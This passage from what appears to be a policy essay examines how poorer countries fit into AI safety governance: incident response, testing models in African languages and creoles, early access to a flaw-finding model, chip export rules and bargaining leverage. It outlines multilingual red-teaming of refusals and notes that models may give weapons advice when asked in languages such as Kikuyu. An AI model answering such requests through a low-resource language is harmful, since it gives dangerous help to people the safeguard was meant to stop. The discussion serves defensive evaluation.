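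A country without a team would also struggle to identify the attacker. OpenAI halted its tests on 19 July after a security alert, but even with its own records to search, it didn't connect them with the break-in at Hugging Face until the next day. A bank with no specialists would probably take much longer and might never learn which company to contact.

Grouping countries by income also hides some of the problem. Barbados counts as high-income, but with only about 280,000 people, it could not easily staff a large security agency. Regional teams would make sense for small states, as would regional GPU pools.

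Testing models in local languages is a cheaper form of protection. On the eve of the Bridgetown summit, the UN's scientific panel released a brief on the value of such tests. Models still perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles.

The work is not complicated. Testers write requests that a model ought to refuse, have native speakers translate them, and ask native speakers to judge the answers. Suppose testers put 500 requests to a model in each of the 25 African languages that Segun and colleagues want covered, and that a speaker can judge 20 answers an hour:

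25 × 500 = 12,500 answers

12,500 ÷ 20 = 625 hours

That is about four months' work for one person, or less than a week for 25 people. Translation and a second opinion on each answer might triple the time, and testers would have to repeat the work for each important new model. It would still cost far less than an outbreak laboratory, so a lack of money does not fully explain why nobody does this routinely for every major model.

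Getting a developer to act on the results is harder. Testers in Nairobi can examine a public chatbot as soon as it is released, but by then Kenyans are already using it. To find a flaw before release, they need early access, which developers currently give mostly to American and British institutes and to firms they choose. At the New Delhi summit, several leading companies voluntarily committed to strengthening their tests in more languages. The Norway–Finland call asks for trusted evaluation in every region, but it does not require developers to fix what an evaluator in Nairobi finds.

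### Access to chips and to the strongest models

Access to frontier models affects computer security as well as economic growth, because a model that finds software flaws can help people exploit or repair them. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding such flaws, from general release. It gave around 50 organisations access so that they could repair important software first. The partners it named were mostly large American companies, such as Apple, Google and Microsoft.

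Starting with these companies made sense because billions of people use their products. A fix to a phone's operating system protects its owner in Lagos as soon as she installs the update. Giving everyone the model would also have helped criminals. But the approach does less for software that is important only locally, such as a Ugandan tax system or a small bank's payment service. Once attackers have a comparable model, the owners of that software may have to defend it without having had the same head start.

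Governments can restrict access as well. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued an export rule that sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen allies could buy advanced AI chips almost freely, most other countries faced a limit, and China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. The rule also restricted the export of the most advanced private model weights. The 18 included no country in Africa, Latin America or South Asia, but they also left out Israel, Poland and Switzerland, so the grouping reflected alliances and worries about smuggling more than wealth.

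The Trump administration rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, before most of it took effect. The underlying law still allows Washington to control exports of chips and models, and a health ministry that depends on an American model has no say in how Washington uses that power. For most poor countries, though, the price of chips and a shortage of reliable electricity are more immediate obstacles.

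Slow access to AI also does harm. Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters story, cites an IMF estimate that AI could add about 4 per cent to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over a decade under the right conditions. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told the Bridgetown summit that AI was in some ways moving faster than safety, but that it needed to spread faster in the Global South. Microsoft sells AI services, so he has an interest in faster adoption, but many African ministers would agree with him that it is needed.

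### Exclusion or protection at the source

At the UN Security Council in September 2026, the DRC's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, said that developing countries could not be "reduced to the role of mere users" of technology designed elsewhere, and that they should not simply receive standards they had not properly helped to write. *AI Safety and the Global Majority*, a series of events and articles from the American think tank Brookings, similarly argues that the summits, the safety institutes and even the technical methods reflect global disparities.

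The defence is that the states that produce frontier AI have to do most of the safety work, because only they and their companies can stop a dangerous model before release. If British testers find that a model will help design a virus, and the company fixes it, people in Kinshasa are safer even though no Congolese official took part. Small groups also tend to agree faster than 193 states. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) credits the early summits' results, including the Bletchley Declaration and the companies' safety commitments, partly to the series' unique format and regular schedule.

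This defence works well for Bletchley, where the United States and China signed the same text, but less well for the declarations of autumn 2026. Neither country joined the Paris Call or appeared on the Norway–Finland list in late September, and President Trump had dismissed concerns about AI risk as a "hoax". Norway and Finland can organise other countries but cannot order OpenAI to delay a model. American state laws and the EU's rules do bind companies, and they probably protect people in Kinshasa more than any of these declarations.

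Even if every African state had signed the Paris Call, the two main producing countries would still have been missing.

Participation matters more for protections that have to work locally. A tester in London may not think to ask a model for instructions in Luganda, or to check its advice for a clinic whose power fails every afternoon. Ugandan officials who helped design the standard would be much more likely to ask for those tests. Including poorer countries here would improve safety as well as fairness.

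Taking part in international AI safety talks does not guarantee a country influence over how models are tested. Kenya signed at Bletchley and Seoul, was the only African founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes in 2024, and signed the Norway–Finland call. It has had more access than almost any other African country, but it still relies on foreign companies to decide which Kenyan languages they test. African governments' own AI strategies also say little about frontier models, so some delegates might have no specific safety requests.

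### What poorer states could bargain with

Indonesia could bargain with WHO because frightened governments needed its virus samples. The danger from AI usually starts in the countries that produce it, so poorer states have no obvious equivalent to withhold.

Southern countries contribute a good deal to the AI industry. In the Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), two Southern civil society coalitions list labour, critical minerals, land, energy and water, which communities in the South supply without the power to shape the result. The coalitions present these contributions as injustices rather than as sources of leverage. Macron and Mottley have both proposed using market access as leverage. The rest of this comparison is inferred from how each resource works.

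- **Data.** A government can withhold future health records or broadcasting archives, and a company that wants a good Hausa model might pay for them. But companies have already copied much of what is online, and no ministry can take it back. Data workers are also easy to replace, since a company can move labelling work from Nairobi to Manila.
- **Minerals.** The DRC mines about three-quarters of the world's cobalt. When it suspended exports in February 2025 and later set quotas, the price more than doubled, so its government can clearly put pressure on buyers. But most cobalt goes into batteries, not AI chips, and Chinese companies own many of the mines and refine most of the ore. The DRC might win better prices or a local refinery this way. It is harder to see how it would win early access to a model in California.
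- **Markets.** Italy's privacy regulator forced OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT from the country for about a month in 2023, and the company added privacy notices and age checks to get back in. India, with far more internet users, could probably demand more than Italy did. Barbados could not do so alone, because a company would lose very little by leaving. The Caribbean Community or the African Union would have a better chance if its members agreed on the same conditions of sale and kept to them.
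- **Votes.** Developing countries have a large majority in the General Assembly. In February 2026 it approved the members of the scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Votes can therefore create institutions and choose their experts. They cannot make Washington or Beijing obey them.

Markets look like the strongest of the four for safety purposes, because a buyer can directly request tests in its own languages, a contact who answers at night, or prompt warning of a serious flaw. These conditions concern the product itself, as did the 10 per cent of vaccine doses in the influenza framework. Buyers would have less leverage over models with published weights, which people can download without buying anything from the developer.

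In AI, the closest equivalent to a virus sample may be evidence that a model has failed. If Kenyan testers discover that a model gives weapons advice when asked in Kikuyu, its developer urgently needs to know. But the testers would have little to bargain with. Once the developer knows the flaw exists, it can hire a translator and find the flaw itself. And while the testers hold out for better terms, anyone who speaks Kikuyu can exploit the flaw.
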